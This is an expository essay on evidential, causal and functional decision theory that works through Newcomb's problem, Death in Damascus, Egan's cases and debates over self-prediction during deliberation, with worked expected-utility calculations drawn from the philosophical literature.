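# Evidential, causal and functional decision theory when agents predict themselves or can rig their own evidence

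## What do the three theories tell an agent to maximize?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probabilities the agent would have on learning that it had performed the act. Causal decision theory (CDT), a family of closely related theories, holds fixed the probabilities of whatever the act cannot cause, and so rates the act by its effects. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a newer proposal, the agent should choose the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting the results everywhere that something runs or models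 that procedure.

The three theories agree in most everyday choices. They disagree when a choice is evidence about something the agent cannot cause, such as a forecast already made about it, its own past behaviour, or a coin that has already landed. Philosophers have argued about such cases for more than fifty years, mostly through a puzzle about two boxes called Newcomb's problem. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue that this puzzle is a poor test of evidential decision theory (EDT) and offer a different case, in which an evidential agent pays to corrupt a signal that it will itself receive. Whether their case succeeds depends on what each theory tells an agent to maximize.

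### Acts, states and outcomes

An act is something the agent can choose to do. A state is a way the world might be, in the respects that matter to the choice. An act and a state together determine an outcome, which includes everything the agent cares about. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change any decision. A probability, or credence, is the agent's confidence that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1.

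The online essay *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk. A walk in the sun has utility 10 without an umbrella and 8 with one. A walk in the rain has utility −5 without one and 2 with one. If the probability of rain is 0.2, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. The walker should therefore leave it at home.

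That sum uses one probability of rain for both acts. This works for rain, but not for the many outcomes whose probability depends on the act. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She reasons that, whether she is going to pass or fail, she will have more fun if she doesn't study, so she shouldn't study. This is a mistake because studying changes her chance of passing.

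To fix the sum, we use conditional probabilities. Pr(S | A) is the probability of a state S given that the agent performs act A. It equals the probability that S and A are both true divided by the probability of A, so it is defined only if the agent gives A a probability above zero. Suppose that the student is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she does not. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she does not, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. The sum is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 for studying and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying, so she should study.

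Conditional probability gives the right answer in the exam case, but it reflects every correlation, causal or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads on the second toss becomes more probable, although the first toss does not affect the second. An act can likewise make a state more probable merely by being a sign of it, which leaves the question of whether the agent should give that sign any weight.

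### Upstream and downstream factors

To put the disagreement into symbols, Isaacs and Levinstein divide each state into two parts, a device they take from Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*. The downstream factors, C, are the features of the world that the act causally influences. The upstream factors, K, are all the rest. "Upstream" here means no more than "not downstream", so K includes events in the agent's past and also events far away that have no causal contact with the agent at all. With Pr for the agent's probabilities and u for its utilities, and with the sign Σ for adding up over all the possibilities, the two older theories tell the agent to maximize these quantities:

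EDT: V(A) = Σ_K Pr(K | A) × [ Σ_C Pr(C | K and A) × u(K, C, A) ]

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K Pr(K) × [ Σ_C Pr(C | K and A) × u(K, C, A) ]

The part in square brackets is the same in both formulas. It is the act's expected value given one possible set of upstream facts, K, including the value of whatever the act might cause. EDT weights each K by its probability given the act, Pr(K | A), while CDT uses its unconditional probability, Pr(K). If the act is not evidence about anything upstream, these probabilities are equal and the two formulas give the same result. This is true of the exam, provided that the student's decision to study is not evidence about upstream facts such as how hard the paper is. Whether she passes belongs to C, and both theories count the effect of studying on it.

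Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential formula, the older of the two, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He saw no difference between preferring an act and preferring the news of it, since "you make the news" (quoted by Gallow). The theory is appealingly simple because it uses only probabilities and utilities, without the notion of cause, which philosophers have never agreed how to define.

### Newcomb's problem

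The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and Robert Nozick brought it into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this, and the predictor can no longer change what is in the boxes.

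| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let q be the predictor's accuracy, understood as the probability that she predicted a given act if the agent performs it, and let utility go by dollars. An evidential agent who considers taking one box supposes that it does so, and on that supposition the million is there with probability q. The value of one box is therefore 1,000,000q. On the supposition that it takes both, the million is there with probability 1 − q, and the value is

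1,001,000 × (1 − q) + 1,000 × q = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q.

Taking one box is better when 1,000,000q exceeds that amount. This happens when 2,000,000q is greater than 1,001,000, so q must be greater than 0.5005. At exactly 0.5005, each act is worth $500,500. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000.

The evidential argument therefore needs a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss. In Gallow's example, bots study a game-show contestant's social media accounts and predict correctly 51 per cent of the time. The sure prize is $10,000, which raises the required accuracy to 0.505, but EDT still favours leaving that prize behind, with an expected payoff of $510,000 against $500,000. The predictor's accuracy can also differ between people who take one box and people who take two. In the original version, EDT recommends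 taking one box whenever the two accuracies add up to more than 1.001.

A causal agent uses the same probability of the million, p, to evaluate both acts, because its choice cannot affect the forecast. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. This is a dominance argument. One act dominates another if it does better in every state, and the lower row of the table does better than the upper row in every column. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the argument with a friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to be as rich as possible. She would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so the agent knows her advice without having to ask.

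The student also made a dominance argument, and it was a bad one. The causal theorist says her case is different because studying would have changed her chance of passing, whereas nothing the agent does now will change what is in the box. The evidential theorist says both arguments have the same flaw, which is that the probability of the states varies with the act.

The causal agent uses the predictor's record to calculate p. If b is the agent's credence that it will take both boxes, and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, then p = 0.99 × (1 − b) + 0.01 × b. An agent that is sure it will take one box values taking one at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000. An agent that is sure it will take both values these acts at $10,000 and $11,000. The values vary greatly with b, but the ranking of the two acts stays the same, as Gallow notes of his own version.

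CDT arose in response to this puzzle. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter that an agent should use the probability that a state would obtain if the agent performed the act, rather than the probability of the state given the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978, named the two theories, and used V for an act's value as news and U for how well it gets the agent what it wants. The version with K and C comes from Brian Skyrms. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of a 1981 paper, added another formulation and argued that the causal theorists share one idea and differ mainly in emphasis. He also objected that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news", and the objection is still known by that phrase. Evidential theorists answer that agents who take one box tend to leave with a million dollars, while those who take both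 tend not to.

### What FDT adds

Both sides of that argument assume that an agent chooses a physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) drop this assumption in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. The agent computes this function, but it may also be computed elsewhere. For example, a predictor with a faithful model of the agent has, in effect, a second copy of the function. An agent that follows FDT considers what would happen if the function returned each possible act, and counts the results wherever the function is computed.

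Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. Both show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but they match because both depend on the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, in which two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function's output. Causal dependence is a special case of it, but mere correlation is not. If a calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

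Isaacs and Levinstein observe that, given this, FDT needs no new equation. It keeps the causal formula but moves the boundary between K and C, so that a factor is upstream only if it does not depend, causally or subjunctively, on the output of the agent's decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is upstream of the agent's hand reaching for a box but downstream of the procedure, since the predictor consulted a model of that procedure before she filled the box or left it empty.

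What then stays in K? In the model that Yudkowsky and Soares use, it is whether the predictor has got this agent right, which has probability 0.99 whatever the agent decides. Given that she is right, an output of "one box" means a full box and $1,000,000, and an output of "two boxes" means an empty one and $1,000. Given that she is wrong, the two outputs yield $0 and $1,001,000. Hence

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

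two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

and the functional agent takes one box. The causal agent's treatment of the same facts is a mirror image. It holds fixed what the predictor forecast and reckons that its act will settle whether she was right. The functional agent holds fixed whether she is right and reckons that its decision settles what she forecast.

FDT's figures match EDT's, but its reason for taking one box is different, and in other cases the two theories give different verdicts. Suppose that a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. The lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so it stays in K for both FDT and CDT, and under both theories an agent who enjoys smoking should smoke. Under EDT, the agent should abstain if smoking is still evidence of the lesion once the agent has taken account of its own cravings, but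 some evidential theorists deny that it is.

The second copy of an agent's decision procedure can be in another agent as well as in a predictor. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) introduces functional decision theory with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who sit in separate rooms and reason in the same way. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each twin receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with a twin in place of the predictor. A causal agent defects because its choice has no effect on the other room. An evidential agent cooperates because its cooperation would be a good sign about the twin. A functional agent cooperates because it reasons that one algorithm produces both choices, and that it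 will get more if the algorithm returns "cooperate".

Yudkowsky and Soares also state the three theories using causal graphs, diagrams with a node for each variable and arrows for influence. An evidential agent treats its act as evidence and updates the whole graph. A causal agent sets the value of the node for its act and updates only the variables that the act influences. A functional agent does the same with an earlier node, the output of its decision function, which influences both its act and the predictor's forecast. The method assumes that someone can draw the arrows correctly. It also requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function returns a value it does not return, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that they have no full account of such suppositions.

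FDT was developed mostly outside universities. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, and to his long exchanges on the web forum LessWrong, especially with Wei Dai. In March 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked on the theory, announced a paper introducing it, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (MIRI, *New paper*, 2017). Soares wrote the paper with the philosopher Ben Levinstein, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published it three years later. FDT also had forerunners in academic philosophy, including David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham.

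### Prediction by others and prediction by oneself

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is someone other than the agent. Her forecast is an event in the world, separate from the agent's beliefs, and it matters because she acted on it. Critics can object to such cases on the grounds that no such predictor exists, or that a predictor who pays people based on their choices has rigged the game against one theory.

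Self-prediction is an agent's own belief about what it does or will do in a given situation, and it requires no separate forecaster. The credence b used earlier is a self-prediction, and it determines how full the causal agent expects the box to be. Self-prediction can also connect one occasion with another. For example, a woman may not remember whether she locked the door last night, but know that she treats it the same way every night. If she walks past it tonight without turning the key, she learns something about last night. Tonight's act cannot affect last night's door, so an agent following CDT assigns the same probability to the door having been unlocked whichever act it considers. An evidential agent lets that probability depend on the act. For a functional agent, the answer depends on whether the same procedure, given the same input, produced the behaviour on both nights. If it did,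 the agent treats last night's door as downstream of the procedure.

Isaacs and Levinstein base their case against EDT on this second kind of prediction, which they describe as "entirely mundane". Their agent is certain that it always makes the same decision when it sees the same signal, and they add that the case still works if the agent is slightly less than certain. The agent mainly cares about the result of a fair coin that others tossed before it had any choice to make. The coin does not depend on the agent's act or on the output of its decision procedure, so it is upstream for both CDT and FDT. The probability of heads can vary with what the agent does only in the evidential formula.

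## What should an agent do when each choice suggests that another would have been better?

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent prefers to take both boxes no matter how confident it is that it will take them. In other cases, becoming confident that it will choose one act can make it prefer another, so making up its mind gives it a reason to change it. Gibbard and Harper described one such case in 1978. Andy Egan published more in 2007, and causal theorists still disagree about what a causal agent should do in them.

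### Death in Damascus

Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for it tomorrow. Yesterday he predicted which city the agent would be in and wrote it in his appointment book, and he must go to that city whatever the agent now does. The agent dies if it is there too and lives otherwise. Death's predictions are perfect, and the agent knows all of this. In Levinstein and Soares's version, the agent values its life at $1,000, staying in Damascus is free, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1.

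| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Agent flees to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

Let s be the agent's credence that it will stay. Because Death is never wrong, s is also its credence that Death will be in Damascus. Neither act can change the appointment, so a causal agent uses the same s to evaluate both:

U(stay) = 1,000 × (1 − s)

U(flee) = 999 × s − 1 × (1 − s) = 1,000s − 1

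| Credence in staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | CDT favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 999 | fleeing |
| 0.9 | 100 | 899 | fleeing |
| 0.6 | 400 | 599 | fleeing |
| 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 | neither |
| 0.4 | 600 | 399 | staying |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1 | staying |

An agent that is 90 per cent sure it will stay should therefore flee. If it accepts this and becomes certain that it will go to Aleppo, it also becomes certain that Death will be there. The bottom row of the table then applies, so it should stay. If it now resolves to stay, the top row applies and it should flee. Neither act is ratifiable, because neither still looks best when the agent supposes that it has finally decided on it.

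EDT consistently recommends staying, because the agent expects to die if it stays and to die a dollar poorer if it flees. A functional agent also stays, because Death predicts by running the agent's decision procedure. If the procedure had returned "flee", Death would have written down Aleppo. None of these agents escapes, but the evidential and functional agents keep their dollar.

The instability arises even when the predictor is imperfect. In Gallow's version, life is worth 10, travel is free, and Death leans towards guessing Damascus. Death is in Damascus with probability 0.9 if the agent goes to Damascus, but in Aleppo with probability only 0.6 if the agent goes to Aleppo. If a is the agent's credence that it will go to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 9 − 5a and Damascus is worth 1 + 5a. CDT favours Aleppo when a is below 0.8 and Damascus when a is above 0.8. Gallow is disturbed that this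 reversal is foreseeable, since the agent knew from the start that going to Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there. He argues that a theory of rational choice should take this into account in its initial recommendation.

### When an act is evidence about its own effects

In Egan's cases, the act is a symptom of a condition that determines what the act will cause, and nobody predicts anything. His best-known example is the Psychopath Button, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

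*Egan and Agents* explains that pressing the button looks like a good bet under CDT because Paul begins with a low credence that he is a psychopath, and CDT holds that credence fixed. EDT recommends not pressing, because pressing would be strong evidence that he was about to kill himself. Egan thinks it would be irrational to press, and *Egan and Agents* reports that philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly agreed in informal polls. Lewis had compared evidential agents to ostriches for choosing acts that merely avoid bad news. *Egan and Agents* replies that Paul would be just as much of an ostrich if he ignored the news that the button would probably kill him.

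Levinstein and Soares take the numbers for a related case, Murder Lesion, from a 2012 paper by the causal theorist James Joyce. The agent has a gun aimed at a despot and cares only about its country. Killing him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30 because he will take revenge, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake. Eighty per cent of people with the lesion shoot, and those who shoot all miss, while 10 per cent of people without it shoot, and those who shoot all hit.

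If the agent starts with the population's rate of 0.2 as its credence that it has the lesion, the value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and CDT recommends shooting. But 16 per cent of the population have the lesion and shoot, while 8 per cent shoot without it, so two thirds of those who shoot will miss. An agent that becomes certain it will shoot therefore values shooting at about −16.7, and CDT now recommends not shooting. Only about 5 per cent of those who do not shoot have the lesion, so an agent that is certain it will not shoot values shooting at about 7.9, and CDT recommends shooting again. An evidential agent compares −16.7 with 0, the value of not shooting, and doesn't shoot.

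FDT's verdicts depend on how the condition relates to the agent's decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares suggest that a psychopath is simply someone who would do certain things in certain circumstances. On that view, whether the agent is a psychopath depends on what its procedure would return, so an agent following FDT reasons that it would be a psychopath if it pressed the button, and it refrains.

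The lesion is harder to handle because it cannot alter what a mathematical function returns. Levinstein and Soares therefore add wiring to the story. Lesioned agents are more likely to have wiring that can force them to shoot, and the others are more likely to have wiring that can force them to abstain. The wiring takes over with probability y, and otherwise the agent does whatever FDT recommends. Only the cases where the wiring does not take over matter to the choice. The chance of a lesion in those cases is still 0.2 and shooting is worth 2, so the output "shoot" adds 2 × (1 − y) and the functional agent shoots.

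Levinstein and Soares accept that agents who shoot may do worse on average than those who don't, because of factors that FDT cannot control. But the verdict to shoot depends more on the added wiring than on FDT, because a causal or evidential agent that knew its wiring was idle would also put the chance of a lesion at 0.2 and shoot.

### Deliberating until the options tie

Joyce argues that in these cases a causal agent should not act on its first calculation. He builds on Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the result of a calculation is itself evidence. In the earlier example, the agent is 90 per cent sure it will stay in Damascus, and it calculates that staying is worth 100 and fleeing 899. Because it believes that it maximizes causal expected utility, this result should make it more confident that it will flee, and therefore more confident that Death is in Aleppo. If its credence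 in staying falls to 0.6, the values become 400 and 599, so the credence should fall further. If it falls to 0.4, staying looks better and the credence should rise again.

The rule for adjusting the credence can vary, as long as the agent becomes more confident that it will perform whichever act looks better, without jumping to certainty. Deliberation ends at a credence of 0.5005 in staying, where the two acts tie and the agent would learn nothing new from another calculation. In Murder Lesion, the acts tie when the agent's credence that it has the lesion is 0.25, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.32 that it will shoot. With the Psychopath Button, the agent ends up confident that it won't press, and Levinstein and Soares grant that this is close to the right answer.

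Reaching such an equilibrium settles what the agent should believe about its choice, but not what it should then do. Joyce holds that the agent may choose either act. Frank Arntzenius thinks that CDT is ultimately a guide to the agent's beliefs, not to which act is rational. In 1986, William Harper thought that the agent should choose at random, giving each act its equilibrium probability.

Levinstein and Soares assume that the agent decides by flipping a mental coin weighted in this way. The agent then flees just under half the time, and each time it pays a dollar to die in Aleppo, knowing that it would die anyway. It can tell itself that it would have lived if it had stayed, which they call "cold comfort". The loss is larger in Murder Lesion. If the correlation between shooting and the lesion were nearly perfect, the agent would shoot about a quarter of the time, almost always miss, and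 average about −7.5, whereas never shooting would have given it 0.

Joyce's own view allows this behaviour but doesn't require it, since it also allows an agent to put the gun down at every tie. Levinstein and Soares reply that an agent's credences should match what it tends to do. An agent that always broke ties the same way ought to know that about itself, and once it did, its options would no longer be tied. A defender of Joyce must therefore say that the agent has no idea how it will break the tie, or accept that it will sometimes shoot.

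### News about the world and news about the act

Gallow would revise CDT rather than have the agent deliberate longer. He agrees with other causal theorists that an agent should disregard the evidence an act gives about how good the world already is. But an act can also give evidence about how much good it will do, and he thinks a causal agent should take that evidence into account.

In Gallow's version of Death in Damascus, an agent that goes to Aleppo should value Aleppo at 4 and Damascus at 6, so it learns that it has done 2 worse than it could have. An agent that goes to Damascus should value Damascus at 1 and Aleppo at 9, so it learns that it has done 8 worse. Gallow recommends Aleppo because choosing it brings less bad news. The answer no longer depends on what the agent expected to do when it began deliberating. EDT also favours Aleppo, but it compares 4 with 1, and those figures include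 how lucky the agent is in where Death is.

The difference matters in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes adds the sure prize whichever act the agent supposes that it performs, so Gallow sides with CDT. Under his rule, the agent should stay when the flight costs $1, because staying does 999 worse than fleeing would have done, while fleeing does 1,001 worse than staying would have done. In Murder Lesion, the agent should not shoot, because shooting does about 16.7 worse than not shooting would have done, while not shooting does about 7.9 worse than shooting would have done. The rule therefore gives the verdicts that CDT's critics ask for in these two cases while still recommending both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

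With three acts, the comparisons can form a circle. In Gallow's example, an agent chooses one of three boxes, P, Q and R, after a prediction that is 80 per cent reliable. If P was predicted, R contains $50; if R was predicted, Q contains $100; and if Q was predicted, P contains $150. When we compare two boxes at a time by subtracting the improvement news for one from that for the other, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. David Barnett, who agrees with Gallow about choices between two acts, accepts that the agent's preferences should form this circle. Gallow thinks circular preferences are irrational. He adapts a voting rule that gives priority to the stronger reasons and discards the weakest, which leaves P above Q and Q above R.

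### One name for several theories

The opposite kind of instability arises when each choice suggests that it was the right one. Gallow replaces Death with a fairy godmother who leaves a cake, worth 10 to the agent, in the city where she predicted the agent would go. As before, the prediction is right with probability 0.9 if the agent goes to Damascus and 0.6 if it goes to Aleppo. If a is the agent's credence that it will go to Aleppo, going to Aleppo is now worth 1 + 5a and going to Damascus 9 − 5a. According to standard CDT, the agent should therefore go to Aleppo if a starts out above 0.8. Gallow objects that the agent could change this advice just by intending to go to Damascus, since a would then drop below 0.8.

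Causal theorists give four kinds of answer to cases like this. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sorts them using a table in which letters stand for the agent's payoffs. The agent chooses Up or Down, and a nearly perfect predictor has already predicted the choice.

| | Predicted Up | Predicted Down |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses Up | a | b |
| Agent chooses Down | c | d |

EDT compares only a with d, because the predictor is almost never wrong. Weatherson takes a causal theory to be one that chooses Up whenever Up dominates Down, meaning that a is greater than c and b is greater than d. Causal theorists disagree about what to do when a is greater than c but d is greater than b, so that each act is better if the predictor foresaw it. The cake case has this structure, but its predictor is less reliable.

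Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson hold that the agent should then follow EDT, which compares a with d and chooses the act with the larger value. Ralph Wedgwood, Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and Barnett compare a + b with c + d, which for two acts is equivalent to Gallow's comparison of improvement news. Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco say that the agent may choose either act. For Joyce, the answer depends on how confident the agent initially was that it would choose each act.

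In an example that Weatherson derives from a signalling game, a is 34, b is 40, c is 22 and d is 44. Arntzenius and Gustafsson choose Down because d is more than a. Gallow and those who agree with him choose Up because a + b, which is 74, is more than c + d, which is 66. Spencer and Fusco allow both. On Joyce's view, the agent should choose Up if its initial credence in Up was above 0.25, and Down if it was below. A theory that permits either act avoids Gallow's complaint about initial credences, but when the payoffs for two correct forecasts are very unequal, it allows an agent to settle for the much smaller one.

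In Death in Damascus, both inequalities are reversed, because each act is worse than the other if Death predicted it. The sums still apply, and with a $1 fare they favour staying by 1,000 to 998. The other three answers are harder to apply, because whichever act the agent chooses, the other then looks better. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon suggests that risk aversion explains some of what troubles people about unstable cases, but calls the right causal response to pure instability an open problem. Anyone who uses these cases to object to CDT therefore has to specify which causal theory they are objecting to.

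### An act that every alternative beats

Levinstein and Soares gave the agent a third option because they wanted a case that would count against every standard version. In Death on Olympus, the agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If it dies on the mountain, it gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to it. Dying there is therefore worth $500, while surviving there is worth −$1. Death again predicts perfectly where the agent will be.

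| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Agent climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent would do better in either city than on Olympus, so both cities dominate the mountain and a causal agent will not climb it. It goes to a city, meets Death and gets 0. An evidential agent climbs because climbing is evidence that Death will be on the mountain, and a functional agent climbs because the output of its decision procedure determines where Death goes. Both get 500. Levinstein and Soares conclude that the optimal act in this case is causally dominated.

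This case surprises causal theorists less than the unstable cases do. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem is also a dominated act that leaves most of those who choose it better off. Someone who already denies that this is a reason to take one box can treat Olympus the same way, and point out that an agent who meets Death on the mountain could have had 1,000 by staying in Damascus. Levinstein and Soares rely on readers finding the verdict on Olympus clearer than the verdict on Newcomb's problem.

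Gallow concedes, however, that his causal theory recommends a dominated act in unusual cases. It doesn't do so on Olympus. When two acts are compared, the dominating one always brings better improvement news, so the theory can recommend a dominated act only when its comparisons form a circle. In a later paper, *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that the difficulty is general, because no plausible theory with stable advice satisfies the sure thing principle. This principle, due to Leonard Savage, holds that an agent that would prefer one act to another whether or not some event occurred should also prefer it without knowing whether the event occurred. The dominance argument for taking both boxes draws on the same idea, so a causal theorist who wants stability has to limit a kind of reasoning that helped to motivate CDT.

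### Paying for a coin toss

In Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), travel to either city is free, but for a small fee a merchant will toss a fair coin that sends the agent to Aleppo on heads and to Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether the agent will accept, but not how the coin will land. An agent that chooses a city for itself is almost certain to die, while one that buys the toss has an even chance of living.

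*On Dicing with Death*, Lu's undergraduate dissertation defending CDT, reproduces Ahmed's payoffs, with life worth 10 and the fee written as Δ.

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the toss | −Δ | 10 − Δ | 10 − Δ | −Δ |

Let p be the agent's credence that Death is in Aleppo. Staying in Damascus is worth 10p, and going to Aleppo is worth 10 × (1 − p). The coin is fair wherever Death is, so the toss is worth 5 − Δ. The two cities' values add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more. CDT therefore ranks at least one city above the toss for any p, however small the fee. EDT values each city at about 0 and the toss at 5 − Δ, so an evidential agent pays. A functional agent also pays, because if its procedure returns "buy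 the toss", Death can only guess the city.

Ahmed takes this to refute CDT, but not every causal theory refuses the merchant's offer. Under Gallow's rule, an agent that goes straight to a city learns that the toss would have been better by 5 − Δ, while one that buys the toss learns only that it could have saved the fee. The rule therefore favors the toss as long as the fee is below 2.5. Ahmed's argument works against theories that compare the acts using a single credence about where Death is, including Joyce's.

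Lu defends the refusal. He argues that the agent does not need the merchant, because it can randomize in its head or toss the coin it would have paid him. Ahmed's story blocks this reply if Death can foresee everything except the merchant's toss, but Lu doubts that the agent could coherently believe this. Death might predict by fitting a statistical model to the agent's past, but meeting Death is a new situation, and the old patterns may not hold. Death might instead simulate the agent's reasoning, but a causal agent's reasoning ends in a tie, so a perfect simulation would end in one too and not reveal where the agent goes.

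This works against a Death who can only follow the agent's reasons. It fails if Death also simulates whatever breaks the tie. Levinstein and Soares describe the agent's mental coin this way, since Death can foresee how it will land even though the agent cannot.

Lu also tries to explain why the toss seems attractive. He imagines a goalkeeper who saves 99 per cent of penalties by reading the kicker's movements. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. Using it is clearly sensible, and CDT recommends it, because it deprives the goalkeeper of the information he needs. Lu then imagines a goalkeeper with the same record who picks a side as soon as the kicker walks onto the pitch, and closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would now leave a scar without helping the kicker, and that people want to buy the merchant's toss because they confuse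 Death with the first goalkeeper, who watches the kicker move.

An evidential theorist will reject the verdict on the goalkeeper with closed eyes. If he stops 99 per cent of the shots that players aim themselves but only half of the random ones, kickers who use the gadget will score far more often. Lu concedes that causal agents will do badly against Death if the story is coherent and they have no free way to randomize. His final defence is that rationality only requires an agent to do its best in the situation it faces. Causal theorists give the same explanation for why people who take both boxes rarely get the million.

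## Can an agent predict its own choice while it is still deciding?

Joyce's causal agent deliberates by revising its credence in each of its own acts until the acts tie in expected utility. An evidential agent also needs credences in its own acts before it can evaluate any of them, because the usual definition of Pr(S | A) divides by the probability of A. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a deliberating agent has no such credences, and Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends much the same view.

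The view that deliberation crowds out self-prediction applies only while an agent is making up its mind. Other people can still give odds on what the agent will do, and so can the agent the day before. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of the view. On the weak thesis, a deliberating agent does not give any of its options a probability of one or zero. On the strong thesis, it gives them no probabilities at all. EDT can accept the weak thesis, but the strong one seems to rule out probabilities that EDT's formula needs.

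### The betting argument

Philosophers often measure a credence by the price at which an agent would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. If that price is 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, the agent's credence in rain is 0.7. Spohn and Levi apply this test to the agent's own acts.

Levi imagines an agent choosing between a and b, and it prefers a. Suppose a is worth 10 to the agent and b is worth 6, and someone offers it a bet that pays 1 if it chooses a. If the bet costs 0.99, the agent can buy it, choose a and finish with 10.01. The same reasoning works at every price below 1, so the fair price is 1. If prices measure credences, the agent is certain it will choose a. But Levi holds that b is no longer an option for an agent that is certain it won't choose b. The only options left are those its decision theory already approves of, so the theory never rules anything out.

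To avoid this result, Levi thinks agents should do without credences in the options they are choosing between. He thinks an agent could have such credences without contradiction, but they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" because the agent could not use them to calculate expected values.

In Spohn's version, an agent's willingness to bet on its own act depends on the net gain, not the odds. Suppose A is worth 5 and B is worth 6. A bet on A that costs 98 and pays 100 has a net gain of 2, which raises the value of A to 7, so the agent should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 0.1 and pays 0.6 has much better odds, but it raises the value of A only to 5.5, so the agent should decline it and do B. No ratio of price to prize separates the good bets from the bad ones, so the agent has no betting rate for A. Spohn adds that the agent doesn't need one, since it will choose the act it likes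 most, however probable that act is.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects using bets to measure these credences. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but the chance to win a million dollars by doing so would keep him awake worrying. A bet on one's own choice interferes with the choice in a similar way, so the price an agent would pay for the bet is a poor guide to what it believed before the offer. Hájek also denies that an agent who is sure it will choose rationally must be sure what it will choose. It may still have to work out which act is rational, and until it does, the other acts remain possibilities. Even someone who is certain they won't order the white wine is still able to order it.

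Hájek thinks a deliberating agent usually has better evidence about its choice than onlookers do. It knows how it has chosen before, and it can notice which way it is leaning. He follows Joyce, who argued in 2002 that an agent's own volition screens off the other evidence, meaning that this evidence adds nothing once the agent takes its volition into account.

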